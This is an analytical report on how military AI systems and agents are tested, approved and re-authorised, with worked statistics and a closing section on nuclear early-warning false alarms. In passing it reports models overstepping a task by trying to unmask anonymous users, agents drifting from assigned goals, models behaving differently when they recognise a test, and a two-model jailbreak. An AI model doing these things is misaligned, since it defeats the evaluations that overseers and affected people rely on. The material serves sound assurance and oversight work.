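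Approval evidence is not always limited to declared tasks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out operational testing for AI, calls for a separate test dataset that includes unfamiliar and erroneous inputs, and for a measure of how often the system "performed unintended tasks". Testers who follow it will therefore collect some evidence about what a system does outside its declared tasks. But the manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI, which includes language models, although it promises an update when test procedures mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves generative AI to later editions, and it describes traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Approval evidence is therefore most likely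 to be limited to declared tasks for generative AI, where the gap between approved tasks and capabilities is largest. Classified programmes may test more widely than the public record shows, a caveat that Richard and colleagues attach to their review of 240 documented testing practices.

Whether users can access a model's untested behaviour depends on policy as well as engineering. Defense One (2026) reports that the January strategy requires every Pentagon contract for AI services to include an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days. Vendors therefore cannot use those contracts to restrict a model to tested tasks. A force could still set its own limits, but the leadership wants to use the models broadly. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, on "using the max capabilities" of commercial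 models.

Much of the detailed case about agents is inference. Richard and colleagues ran no trials, and they reason from how agents work to what existing tests would miss. Their basic point doesn't depend on trials, because users can type untested questions into any system that accepts free text.

The premise that some of this behaviour could change a military decision holds for only a small part of the gap. For example, a model approved for summaries can also write limericks, but that ability doesn't need a military evaluation. However, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that systems which advise commanders can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out. The daily target list is a realistic way for that to happen. It is not yet known how many bad outputs staff would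 catch, and officials have not given a figure even for Maven. If staff caught nearly all of them, the premise would lose most of its force.

### The fitness-for-purpose objection

Many testers would say that the argument sets the wrong standard. Nobody rejects a truck because its makers have not tested it as a boat. A system should be fit for its purpose, and a force that uses it for something else has made its own mistake.

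In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, argues that the Pentagon should score models statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and accredit them for specific uses rather than give them blanket approval. Wang and colleagues take a similar view of civilian regulation. They argue that the harm a model does depends on who uses it, for what, and inside which organisation, so evaluating the model in isolation misses much of what matters. They would regulate the technology itself only as a last resort, where rules about its uses are impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefits of regulating it outweigh the costs.

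Testing the planned use is the right place to begin, because most of the benefit and much of the risk will be there. An evaluator with limited time also learns more from testing that use thoroughly than from asking a model thousands of unrelated questions. Even that standard may not be met. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon's contracts with four frontier-model companies moved faster than testing and risk assessment normally allow.

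But the truck comparison works only because a truck cannot take on a different function at a driver's request. Fitness for purpose is a sufficient standard if the declared purpose actually confines the system. The Cipher Brief article seems to reflect this, because it also calls for the work to be done by functions that "only do what you ask" and that testers have accredited for that function. This means engineers would shrink B until it roughly matches M, which is a good answer to the argument from the gap and accepts its logic.

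The Pentagon's current policy instead approves general-purpose models and then permits any lawful use of them. Showing that a model is fit for any lawful purpose would require evidence about a very wide range of tasks, so the objection would imply more testing than most critics call for.

### Shrinking what the system can do

Limiting a system's access can close much of the gap with less work than testing. For example, an agent that cannot send messages cannot send a mistaken order, and a model with no connection to the targeting database cannot rank its entries. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks each proposed action against written rules when the model's output becomes a tool call, and blocks forbidden actions. Testers then have to show that the block works, which is usually easier than predicting everything the agent might try.

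These limits work better on actions than on words. A rule can forbid the agent to reassign a unit without an officer's authorisation. It is much harder to write a rule that lets a model summarise an intelligence report but not give an opinion about the enemy's intentions, because ordinary summaries contain such opinions. Richard and colleagues make the related point that a mission goal in everyday language is less specific than the property a formal proof requires, so proof is better suited to verifying broad limits on behaviour than the quality of judgement.

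Limits also make a tool less useful. If a summariser cannot answer follow-up questions, staff may paste its output into a less restricted tool. An assessor therefore has to consider what staff can do with all the software available to them, which makes a list of permissions less informative.

### What a "full" assessment can mean

No assessment of a general-purpose model can be complete. Nobody can try every prompt, let alone every sequence of tools, and engineers cannot read the model's internal workings well enough to predict what it would do in untested cases. Failures can also be hard to recognise. Evaluators often use another language model to judge an agent's work, but Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which altering the agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

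Nobody should demand a full assessment if "full" means exhaustive, because that would amount to a ban. But exhaustive testing was never possible for ordinary software either, and armed forces did not conclude from this that they should test only the advertised functions.

American defence acquisition already uses the word "capability" in a different sense. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, a system reaches "full operational capability" when it has shown that it can perform all its intended missions. This definition does not cover unintended behaviour.

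A workable definition would cover the behaviour that could foreseeably change a military decision, for one stated configuration of model, data, tools, permissions and users. Evaluators would list the requests and actions that could plausibly affect a decision, including requests outside the declared task and inputs that an enemy has tampered with. For each item, they would either test the behaviour or block it and test the block. They would also spend some time on open-ended exploration to look for behaviour missing from the list. Then they would tell the signing official what remains unexamined.

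Testing of self-driving cars offers a partial model. Developers declare the weather, road types and speeds in which a car may drive itself, and testers sample situations from that domain. Richard and colleagues think the method could transfer to military command, but warn that war is much harder to specify than a road network because an opponent is trying to create situations outside the declared domain. They conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about a whole agentic system, but could support narrower claims about a bounded role if they mature.

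The weak point of the definition is the word "foreseeably", because it depends on what the evaluators think of, and evaluators in a hurry will think of less. Still, a short list that an official can read and challenge is better than saying nothing about what lies outside the mission. How long the assessment stays valid and who should carry it out are separate problems.

### Anthropic's targeting evaluations

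Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published in September 2026, is a useful example of capability assessment by a developer. Anthropic wanted to know what hostile users might do with its products, so it tested whether general-purpose models could find people from scraps of information and write guidance software for drones. The tests covered four of its own models (Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and models from Chinese developers, including Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download.

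One exercise asked models to link social media accounts that belonged to the same person and then sort people by how much they would interest an investigator. Its 200 tasks involved fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Mythos Preview scored highest on both parts. It took about 11 minutes on a typical sample of 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read.

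In another test, models without search tools had to locate 6,000 real photographs with their location data hidden. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7 percent of the photographs within 1 km. Opus 5 had a median error of 181 km. The best human players of a geography game managed 151 km in earlier research, though they worked from different pictures and could look around the scene.

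The researchers also gave the models a week of posts from each of 1,697 Twitter users, from a 2010 dataset, and asked where each user lived. Mythos Preview came closest, with a median error of about 20 km. To check whether the models had memorised the dataset, the researchers gave them 185 users' pseudonyms with no posts, and none did better than always guessing New York.

In the weapons tests, models wrote software to fly a simulated drone into a vehicle, revising it after each of 12 launches. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 percent of launches and a moving one on 47 percent. Across all nine settings, which included camouflage, decoys and evasive driving, Opus 5 hit the target on 20 percent of launches and Mythos Preview on 13 percent.

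The ranking of the models changed with the task. Opus 5 was far behind Mythos Preview on photographs but ahead of it on drones, so an evaluator who had tested only one of those tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. When the researchers read the transcripts of the Twitter exercise, they also found that models regularly tried to identify the anonymous users, although the task was only to locate them. They would have missed this if they had only scored how far off the answers were. In one case, two models took a surname from a memorial post and searched genealogy records, which led them to the right metropolitan area, but their final answers were still about 90 km off.

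Anthropic acknowledges that the social media posts were artificial and sometimes read that way, that the drones flew only in simulation, and that the researchers did not measure how much the models would improve a real user's results. It adds that the location tasks mostly concerned people in large cities and did not replicate locating a moving target on a battlefield. Anthropic calls the drone results "a floor rather than a ceiling" because a determined person would have the internet, real test flights and colleagues.

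The results establish that some behaviour belongs in B, but they leave open most of the practical questions for an official deciding whether to field a particular system. They do not cover how the model performs on classified intercepts, with a targeting platform's tools, or when an analyst has a minute per target. A median error of 37 km does not show whether the model would warn that analyst about the photographs it got badly wrong. The official would need new tests on the actual installation, but would know that "can it locate people?" belongs on the list.

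### From summarising reports to judging an attack

A hypothetical air base near a hostile border presents a harder case than the target list. The base has approval to use a language model to summarise incoming intelligence. Before approval, testers gave the model 500 bundles of old reports, and reviewers found that nearly all the summaries were accurate and left out nothing important. This is good evidence, and it justifies the approval.

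The way officers use the model then gradually changes. They begin by asking for summaries. After a week they ask it to put the most urgent item first, then to say what has changed since the previous day, and then to suggest what might explain the change. Each request is close to the one before it, so none feels like a new use that needs a new approval.

One night three reports arrive within minutes, all describing missile launchers leaving their garrison. The duty officer types, "Is an attack under way?" The model's answer is that the reports are consistent with the opening stage of an attack. The officer has a few minutes to decide whether to send people to the shelters, disperse the aircraft, and ask a superior for permission to strike the launchers.

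The officer can learn very little about that answer from the 500 tests. A good summary is faithful to the reports, but judging whether an attack is coming also requires noticing which reports are missing, working out whether the sources are independent, and admitting when the evidence is too thin. Suppose each report is 10 times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. Three independent reports would together favour an attack by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. If all three describe the same satellite image, the factor is still only 10. A summary that lists all three accurately would pass the original test in both cases.

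The officer formally misused the tool, as a defender of fitness for purpose would say. But the software had just processed all the relevant reports, so the question was an obvious one to ask, and any evaluator who spent an evening in the operations room could have predicted it.

Access limits would help only partly. If the base replaced the text box with a single button marked "summarise", the officer could not type the question. But the summary could still contain the sentence "this activity is consistent with preparations for an attack", and the officer might react to that in the same way.

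A full assessment, in the sense above, would have included the question. Evaluators could have tested the model on records of past exercises and false alarms, including some with duplicated reports and silent sensors, and compared its answers with those of officers working without it. If the model helped, an official could have approved it for that use and written down the conditions. If it did badly, or if nobody had time to test it, the base could have set it to decline such questions and refer the officer to the missile-warning centre, then checked that it still declined when people rephrased the question under pressure.

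Even without that work, the approval could have stated that nobody had tested how well the model could judge whether an attack was under way. The officer would then have known to telephone the warning centre before acting on the model's answer.

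## When a test result still holds in service

The 500 tests at the air base revealed little about judging an attack because they covered a different task. But even tests of the right task would have applied only to the version of the system tested, with the data and connections it had at the time. An official who relies on such results six months later needs a reason to think the system still behaves the same way.

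An assurance case puts that reason in writing. It contains a claim about what the system will do in a stated use, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Richard and colleagues write that a claim without evidence gives people unfounded confidence, and that test data doesn't help anyone make a decision unless it is tied to a claim. They worry most about cases with a clear claim and good data but no sound argument connecting them, because these look complete. An official sees a passing score next to a requirement, and nothing prompts them to ask whether the score applies to the system now in use.

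### A small case for a picture of ships at sea

One of the study's hypothetical systems is an AI agent that maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group. It combines data from surface radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports. When it finds a gap in the picture, it chooses which source to query, and it carries the picture over from one watch of officers to the next. A small assurance case for it, with invented numbers, could look like this:

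- Claim: on patrol in one named sea, at least 90 percent of the agent's updates will show every warship in the area within two nautical miles of its true position.
- Evidence: testers ran 20 trials of six hours each in that sea, with an update every five minutes. They compared all 1,440 updates with the ships' own position logs, and 95 percent met the standard.
- Argument: the system in service is the same as the one in the trials, it will meet similar ships, weather and sources, and 1,440 updates are enough to rule out luck.

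The claim and the evidence are easy to check, but each part of the argument could be false even if nobody made a mistake in the trials. For example, the navy might have replaced the language model since the trials, or an ally might have added a new source of reports.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary testing

Richard and colleagues studied whether arguments like this one hold for AI agents in military command. The question is practical because in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing" throughout.

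The researchers screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document described it well enough to show what testers examine, at what stage, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, whom they chose through personal contacts, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They then worked out what each method takes for granted about the system under test, and kept an assumption only if the description stated it or directly implied it. This left eight assumptions in four groups:

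- Specifiability: testers can define the relevant behaviour in advance, they know what inputs the system will receive, and they know which tools and other systems it will connect to.
- Stability: repeated trials are independent samples of one steady process, evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and the system's objective stays fixed.
- Composability: a component's own test results remain a reliable guide to its behaviour inside the larger system, and testers can work out how the whole will behave from its parts and their specified connections.
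- Supervisability: a person understands the system well enough, and has enough time and authority, to stop it.

Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight. They base this on public documents and reasoning rather than trials. Most of the relevant literature was written before agents entered service, and formal documents tend to leave out informal practice, such as the continuous re-authorisation that some software teams already do. The study is therefore better evidence about published methods than about any particular programme. It also mostly leaves out supervisability, because that depends on experiments with operators.

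### Behaviour, inputs and connections

The earlier example of the two unit transfers showed that testers can put a harmless action and a dangerous one in the same class. Testers who try to define behaviour in advance face another problem with agents, which can reach a good final answer by a bad method that the answer doesn't reveal.

Suppose the ship agent cannot identify a distant contact and asks a submarine to transmit its sonar data. The data identify the contact and improve the tactical picture, but an enemy could use the transmission to locate the submarine. A test that scores only the tactical picture would count this as a success. Testers would have to judge the agent's whole sequence of steps, and someone would have to define which sequences are acceptable.

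The agent's freedom to choose its sources also makes results harder to interpret. Testers might run it in clear weather and in heavy rain to measure how much rain reduces its accuracy. If the agent relies more on allied reports when it rains, the two sets of trials differ in sources as well as weather. A drop in accuracy could come from the rain, from poor allied reports, or from the agent's decision to use them. Testers can separate these causes by recording every query and repeating the trials many times, but this takes much longer than a simple comparison.

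The list of connections may also change. If an allied navy joins the task group with its own reporting network, the agent can start using a source that did not exist during the trials. Richard and colleagues note that a new ally also brings its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules, so a connection that seems technical can change who is responsible for the information in the picture.

### Repeated trials and compounding error

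Language models can give different results for the same input on different runs, even at settings that users expect to make them repeatable. Agents vary more because an early difference affects every later step. Two staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and receive different plans without either making a mistake. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of 10 recent designs for coordinating several agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

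Testers can still measure a variable system by repeating the test, but they have to count the repetitions correctly. The 1,440 updates in the ship trials are not 1,440 separate pieces of evidence. If the agent mistakes a tanker for a warship at noon, it will probably do so again at five past. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of updates, m is the number in each trial, and ρ is the correlation between updates from the same trial. With n = 1,440, m = 72 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 39. The margin of error around the 95 percent result is then nearly 7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point if the updates were independent. The true rate could therefore be below 90 percent, so the trials do not support the claim.

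Small error rates also compound over a long task. Suppose the agent must get all 20 steps right to produce a correct update, and gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct update is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

Independence means that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. An agent's steps are unlikely to be independent, because each uses the results of earlier ones. Without independence, 99 percent accuracy at each step can lead to quite different outcomes. A wrong clock setting might ruin every step in 1 percent of runs, while nothing goes wrong in the rest. Each step is then still right 99 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the updates are good. Alternatively, the mistakes might be spread out so that no run has more than one. Each of the 20 steps then spoils a different 1 percent of the updates,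 leaving only 80 percent good.

The true figure could be even lower, because testers may have measured the 99 percent on single steps with clean inputs. In a long run, the agent works with a growing record of its own earlier queries and conclusions. If this reduced its reliability to 97 percent on each of the last 10 steps, the chance of a run without mistakes would be 0.99¹⁰ × 0.97¹⁰, or about 67 percent. But an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes could do better than any of these figures. Testers can find out only by running the whole task many times and counting how often the agent succeeds.

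### Evidence that goes out of date

Military software teams usually keep test evidence valid by freezing the approved version and retesting when someone changes it. This works if behaviour changes only when the software does, but an agent with memory can start to behave differently while its software stays the same.

Suppose that on Tuesday night the ship agent sees a contact that is not broadcasting its identity, guesses that it is a fishing boat, and saves the guess. By Friday, after several changes of watch, the picture shows a fishing boat with no sign that the label was a guess. The agent pays less attention to the contact, and the officer on duty has no reason to question the label. Nobody has declared a change, so nothing prompts a new test. The navy could prevent this by wiping the agent's memory every night, but it bought the agent partly to carry the picture from one watch to the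 next.

The agent's objective can also shift. If it starts spending most of its queries on the northern part of the area, it may be responding sensibly to new intelligence or it may have misread the commander's orders, and the queries look the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually moved away from their assigned goals during long tasks, and they found no standard test for distinguishing this drift from useful adaptation.

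Declared changes are simpler because everyone knows when they happen, but someone still has to decide which test results still hold afterwards. If the navy replaces the ship agent's language model, earlier tests of the radar feed should still hold because the feed does not depend on the model. Tests of how well the agent identifies ships do not carry over. Tests of a separate program that blocks forbidden messages probably still hold, provided the new model sends its messages through the same program. Forces can sort results this way only if the original assurance case recorded which component each result depended on. They will have to do so often if they keep to the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting frontier models.

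### When the parts pass and the whole fails

Engineers normally test components first and then concentrate on the connections between them. They expect a component's earlier results to be a good guide to how it will behave after integration, though not a perfect one.

A system of AI agents can fail even when every agent is accurate. Suppose one agent reports a ship's position at 12:00 and another reports the same ship's position at 12:06. At 20 knots the ship has moved two nautical miles, so an agent that merges the reports without their times may show two ships. Ordinary integration testing often catches mistakes like this in conventional software, because the data is exchanged in a fixed format that includes the time. But agents often exchange summaries in everyday language, which may leave the time out.

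Errors can also become more convincing as agents pass them on. "Possibly a warship" in one agent's report can become "a warship" in the next agent's summary, and a third agent may treat it as fact.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers who used two models together obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied with less than 3 percent of such requests. The attackers chose the combination deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often a military system would fail by accident. But it is strong evidence that testers cannot establish the safety of a system by testing its models one at a time.

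### What the Pentagon's guidebook asks testers to measure

The Department of Defense had reached some similar conclusions about simpler AI in its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing. Traditional test plans depend on interpolation. If an aircraft flies well at 300 and 400 knots, engineers can assume it flies well at 350, and they know from physics where such assumptions fail, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for machine learning. A small change in the input can greatly change the output, so an image detector could fail in conditions between two in which it passed. This is the main reason the department concedes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

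The guidebook still expects a lot of testing, with average and worst-case performance measured separately because a good average can hide rare but severe errors. Testers can estimate the average from a planned sample of conditions. To find the worst cases, they have to search, using each result to choose the next test, much as an attacker would look for a weakness.

Testers also have to check that the developers' score reflects what commanders need. For a detector that labels warships, testers would measure recall, the share of real warships that it finds, and precision, the share of its "warship" labels that are correct. Developers can train a system to raise one at the expense of the other. The guidebook gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose contractor is rewarded only for catching attacks. Training would then make the detector sound the alarm so readily that troops could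 not use it.

Engineers can limit the damage from a model that is usually good but sometimes fails badly by pairing it with a simpler, more dependable one. A monitor selects which model to use for each input. This makes the system safer if the monitor works, but testers also have to establish that the monitor detects when the main model is unreliable, that it switches in time, and that the simpler model performs well enough when it takes over.

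The guidebook's advice about monitoring after fielding fits agents less well. It recommends watching for drift, a fall in performance as conditions change, which it says testers typically detect by comparing recent inputs with the data used to build and test the model. That comparison could reveal that the ship agent was seeing new kinds of vessel, but not that it had filled its memory with bad guesses about familiar ones. Richard and colleagues would also monitor the agent's behaviour, including which tools it uses and in what order. The department left generative AI to later editions, so this is more a gap in coverage than a disagreement.

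### Test data and conditions in the field

A test result holds in service only if the test data resemble what the system will encounter there. Developers usually set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing. Testing on these data shows whether the model has learned something general or memorised its training examples. But the test data have the same gaps as the rest, so if all the images came from one harbour in sunny weather, an excellent score is no evidence of how the system will perform in fog.

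Even a change in the mix of vessels can mean that a test result no longer holds. Suppose a detector finds 98 percent of large ships and 70 percent of small boats. If 90 percent of the vessels in the test are large, it finds 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 70, or about 95 percent overall. On a coast where only 40 percent are large, it finds 0.4 × 98 + 0.6 × 70, or about 81 percent, even though its detection rate for each type is the same. Testers can guard against this fairly easily by reporting results separately for each type of vessel, so that an official can recalculate the overall rate for a new area.

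A change in what the data mean is harder to deal with. If smugglers learn that the navy ignores fishing boats, they will start to look and move like fishing boats. The inputs may look much the same as before, but the label "fishing boat" is no longer a good sign that a vessel is harmless. Recalculating the old results does not help, so the navy needs new examples of vessels whose identity it has checked.

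Simulation can create conditions that testers could never arrange at sea, such as a large enemy fleet, and can run thousands of cases. The Department of Defense recommends it for this reason but warns that models can depend on features of the data that people consider irrelevant. A simulator might reproduce the shape of every ship correctly but get the texture of the waves wrong. If the model had learned to use the waves, its simulated results would be misleading, and the simulator's designers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

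Deliberate attack is a separate problem, because an enemy looks for the inputs that do the most harm. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on ordinary images might be wrong every time about a ship with one particular paint pattern. An enemy could also broadcast false positions, or corrupt the training data before the navy bought the system. Checking that messages have the right format and plausible values does not stop false messages that have both. Testers therefore need people who try to deceive the system. Any weakness these people find is real, but if they find none, a more skilful or patient enemy might still succeed.

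A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test it can recognise is weaker evidence of how it will behave in service.

### Narrower claims that testers could support

The published methods cannot support a claim as broad as "the agent maintains an accurate picture", so Richard and colleagues propose 10 narrower types of claim that more mature methods might support.

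Some of these limit what the agent is for and how it may act. The navy could claim only that the agent gives advice, in one sea, using a fixed list of sources. It could also claim that the agent never asks a submarine to transmit without an officer's approval. Testers can use the recorded sequence of actions to check whether the agent followed a rule like that, even if it words its messages differently on each run. Because the agent's behaviour varies, the claim might have to be stated as a probability, for example that the agent follows a given rule in at least 99.9 percent of runs.

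To test claims about changes in an agent's behaviour, testers would first run the same task many times with the model, tools and starting memory held constant to measure normal variation. If the agent's behaviour later moved outside that range, they would look for the cause. They could replay a recorded run using the saved responses from each source, or swap the contents of the memory while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have used memory swaps, with a memory-free agent for comparison, to show that memory caused particular habits in an agent. Swapping works best if the system records the source of each memory when saving it, which few systems do.

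The navy would also want to claim that corrections work. When an officer changes "fishing boat" to "warship", the correction has to reach every summary and every other agent that used the old label. Current designs often fail to do this, and the agents may keep acting on the old label until every copy has been corrected.

Testers can insert known errors into the messages between agents in a group and see which errors spread. They can draw on an existing list of 14 ways such groups fail. Richard and colleagues also want the whole group tested again whenever an agent joins or leaves, since testing a new agent alone shows little about the group. Extra agents that check each message would catch garbled or out-of-range content but could miss a well-written message that is wrong.

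These methods are at very different stages. Checking actions against written rules is close to ordinary software practice and looks usable soon. Predicting new behaviour that emerges when several agents work together is much further off, and the proposed warning signs have no validated thresholds. Many of the methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them under command conditions. Even so, three narrow claims supported by evidence would be more useful to an official than one broad, unsupported claim.

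### Why permission to field has to be renewed

The Pentagon's usual measure of maturity is the technology readiness level, a scale from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has worked in real operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in an operational setting and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five further criteria, each of which a system would have to meet before deployment:

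- Alignment: the system's behaviour matches the commander's goals and limits.
- Justified confidence: test evidence supports people's trust in it.
- Governance: someone oversees the system and controls changes to it throughout its life.
- Data readiness: the training and test data suit the mission.
- Human readiness: operators have the training and procedures to use it properly.

These criteria cover much of what the older scale misses, but someone still has to decide how much of each is enough. Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance of alignment is probably impossible and that a standard would need thresholds, such as no violations of certain limits in extensive tests. A scale that only goes up also suits AI poorly because, as they point out, a system that was ready when a force deployed it can later stop being ready.

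Richard and colleagues conclude that the decision to field an agent has to be "a continuing act". Some of the evidence does not exist when the official signs. Nobody can test what the ship agent will do with three months of accumulated memory until it has that memory, or something very like it.

One way to collect this evidence is to keep a frozen copy of the system as the official approved it. From time to time, testers give the copy a sample of live inputs and compare its answers with those of the agent at sea. If the answers differ, experience has changed the agent's behaviour, and an analyst would have to find out whether the change is an improvement. The frozen copy also guards against a weakness in automatic monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour. If an agent gets worse slowly enough, such a monitor adjusts along with it and never raises an alert.

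Other industries manage approved systems that change. American medical regulators let manufacturers agree in advance on a plan for a limited range of modifications, and aviation and nuclear power have procedures for reassessing systems in service. A military version could allow routine updates within set limits and require new tests when the system's behaviour moved outside them. Nobody yet knows where to set those limits for an agent in command work. They need to be loose enough that officers don't lose a useful tool over harmless changes, but tight enough that renewing an authorisation is still a real check.

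Renewal also costs money at a stage when programmes usually cut their test budgets. The Department of Defense acknowledges that AI programmes will have to keep test teams and equipment that a conventional programme might shrink or close after fielding. A force that cannot afford this could choose a simpler system with no memory and fixed sources, whose test results would stay valid for longer.

The ship agent's approval could state that it ends or narrows if the agent gets a new language model or a new source of reports, moves to another sea, or disagrees with the frozen copy by more than a set amount. The approval would also need to name an officer who watches for these events and can restrict the agent when one occurs. If an ally's network joined on a Saturday night, that officer could exclude its reports from the picture until testers had checked the network, or include them and mark every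 ship that only the new network had reported.

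## Rare events and false alarms in early warning

Early warning of a nuclear missile attack is the hardest case to test. Testers could compare the ship agent's 1,440 updates with the ships' own position logs, but they have no real attack to check a warning system against, because none has ever happened. Harmless events that resemble an attack happen all the time, and a single missed attack or false alarm could be catastrophic.

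The best public count of harmless events comes from a 1980 report by two senators who investigated a run of false alarms for the Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) states that American command posts held 1,622 conferences in 1979 about sensor readings or changes to the sensors. Only 78 of these concerned a possible threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,228 conferences, 69 of them about possible threats.

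In those 18 months, four events each led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One was an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and another was a Soviet training exercise in which one of four missiles seemed to be heading for the United States. The other two were computer faults. Nobody had ever convened the final stage, a conference that includes the president.

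### How many trials a low false-alarm rate needs

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that a warning system reports as an attack. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 ambiguous events a year and a government will accept one false alert a century. The system will assess 100,000 events in that century, so its false-alarm rate can be no higher than 1 in 100,000.

Testers could try to show this by running the system on harmless events and counting its mistakes. If it makes none in n independent trials, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from asking how high the rate p could be before a clean run became implausible. The chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5 percent gives:

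n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show that a system's false-alarm rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a false alarm. Collecting that many would take 300 years at 1,000 events a year. If the system gives one false alarm during testing, the requirement rises to about 474,000 trials.

An official could reasonably choose an easier standard, such as doing better than the existing system. American computers falsely reported a large attack three times in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater studied, or about twice a year. If there are 1,000 events a year, testers could show that a new system beats that rate with about 1,500 trials without a false alarm. But each of those three alarms sent bomber crews to their aircraft, so few governments would accept the same record.

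### What a single alert is worth

Even a system that meets the strict standard would be wrong most times it raised an alert, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that one ambiguous event in a million is a real attack, and that a satellite system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. These numbers are also illustrative. In a million events, the system would on average raise 0.99 correct alerts and 10 false ones. The chance that any given alert is correct is therefore:

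0.99 / (0.99 + 10) ≈ 9 percent

Suppose that commanders treat an alert as real only if a radar confirms it. The radar also detects 99 percent of attacks, but it has a much worse false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, then in a million events both will report a real attack about 0.98 times and a false one 0.01 times. An alert from both sensors is then correct about 99 percent of the time.

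This is why American crews use radar to confirm satellite alerts. But the benefit depends on the two systems' errors being independent. If everything that causes a false alarm in the satellites also causes one in the radar, a joint alert is again right only about 9 percent of the time. Even if only one in 10 of the satellites' false alarms has a cause that also affects the radar, the figure is about 49 percent. Sensors with nothing physical in common can still share an error if their data pass through the same computer or if one AI model merges them.

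If the sensors' errors were independent, testing would also need far fewer trials. For a pair to reach a joint false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, each sensor would need a rate of only about 1 in 316, which testers could show with roughly 950 trials per sensor without a false alarm. But testers would learn very little about shared errors from those trials. A fault that made both sensors give a false alarm together once in 50,000 events would triple the pair's false-alarm rate, and testers would almost certainly not encounter it in 950 trials.

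The least certain number here is the rate of one attack per million events. Nobody knows the true rate, and it changes with politics. If a crisis raised it to one in 10,000, an alert from the satellites alone would be right about 91 percent of the time. Officers would be correct to take the same alert more seriously in a crisis, but a false alarm would then be much more dangerous. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension with Moscow.

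### Missed attacks

Requiring both sensors to agree also increases the chance of missing a real attack. In the example above, the satellites miss 1 percent of attacks, but the pair misses about 2 percent because a miss by either sensor is enough to prevent an alert. If commanders instead acted on an alert from either sensor, they would miss only about one attack in 10,000 but would get roughly one false alert a year instead of one a century. Hart and Goldwater call the balance between missing launches and swamping the staff with irrelevant signals "a continuing problem".

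Detection is easier to test than false alarms in one respect, because countries regularly launch missiles and space rockets. By the rule of three, 300 launches without a miss would show, with 95 percent confidence, a detection rate of at least 99 percent. The older American satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, according to an article published by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, a Russian research centre.

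However, single launches in peacetime are not much like a nuclear attack. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground radars and command posts early in an attack, so the system would have to work with whatever was left. A system may also be better at detecting large attacks than small ones. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concluded that Russia could probably detect a massive attack but could not rely on its system to detect individual launches.

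A sensor that misses launches is also less useful for dismissing false alarms. If a radar reports an attack and the satellites detect nothing, the value of that check depends on how often the satellites miss attacks. With a miss rate of 1 percent, the lack of a detection cuts the odds that an attack is under way by a factor of about 100, while with a miss rate of 50 percent it only halves those odds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) argued in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the decay of Russia's radar and satellite networks was increasing the risk of accidental nuclear war.

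### A test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and three other American command posts showed an all-out Soviet attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, missile crews went on higher alert, bomber crews ran to their aircraft and at least 10 fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. After six minutes, leaders decided against retaliation because satellite data had not confirmed any missiles.

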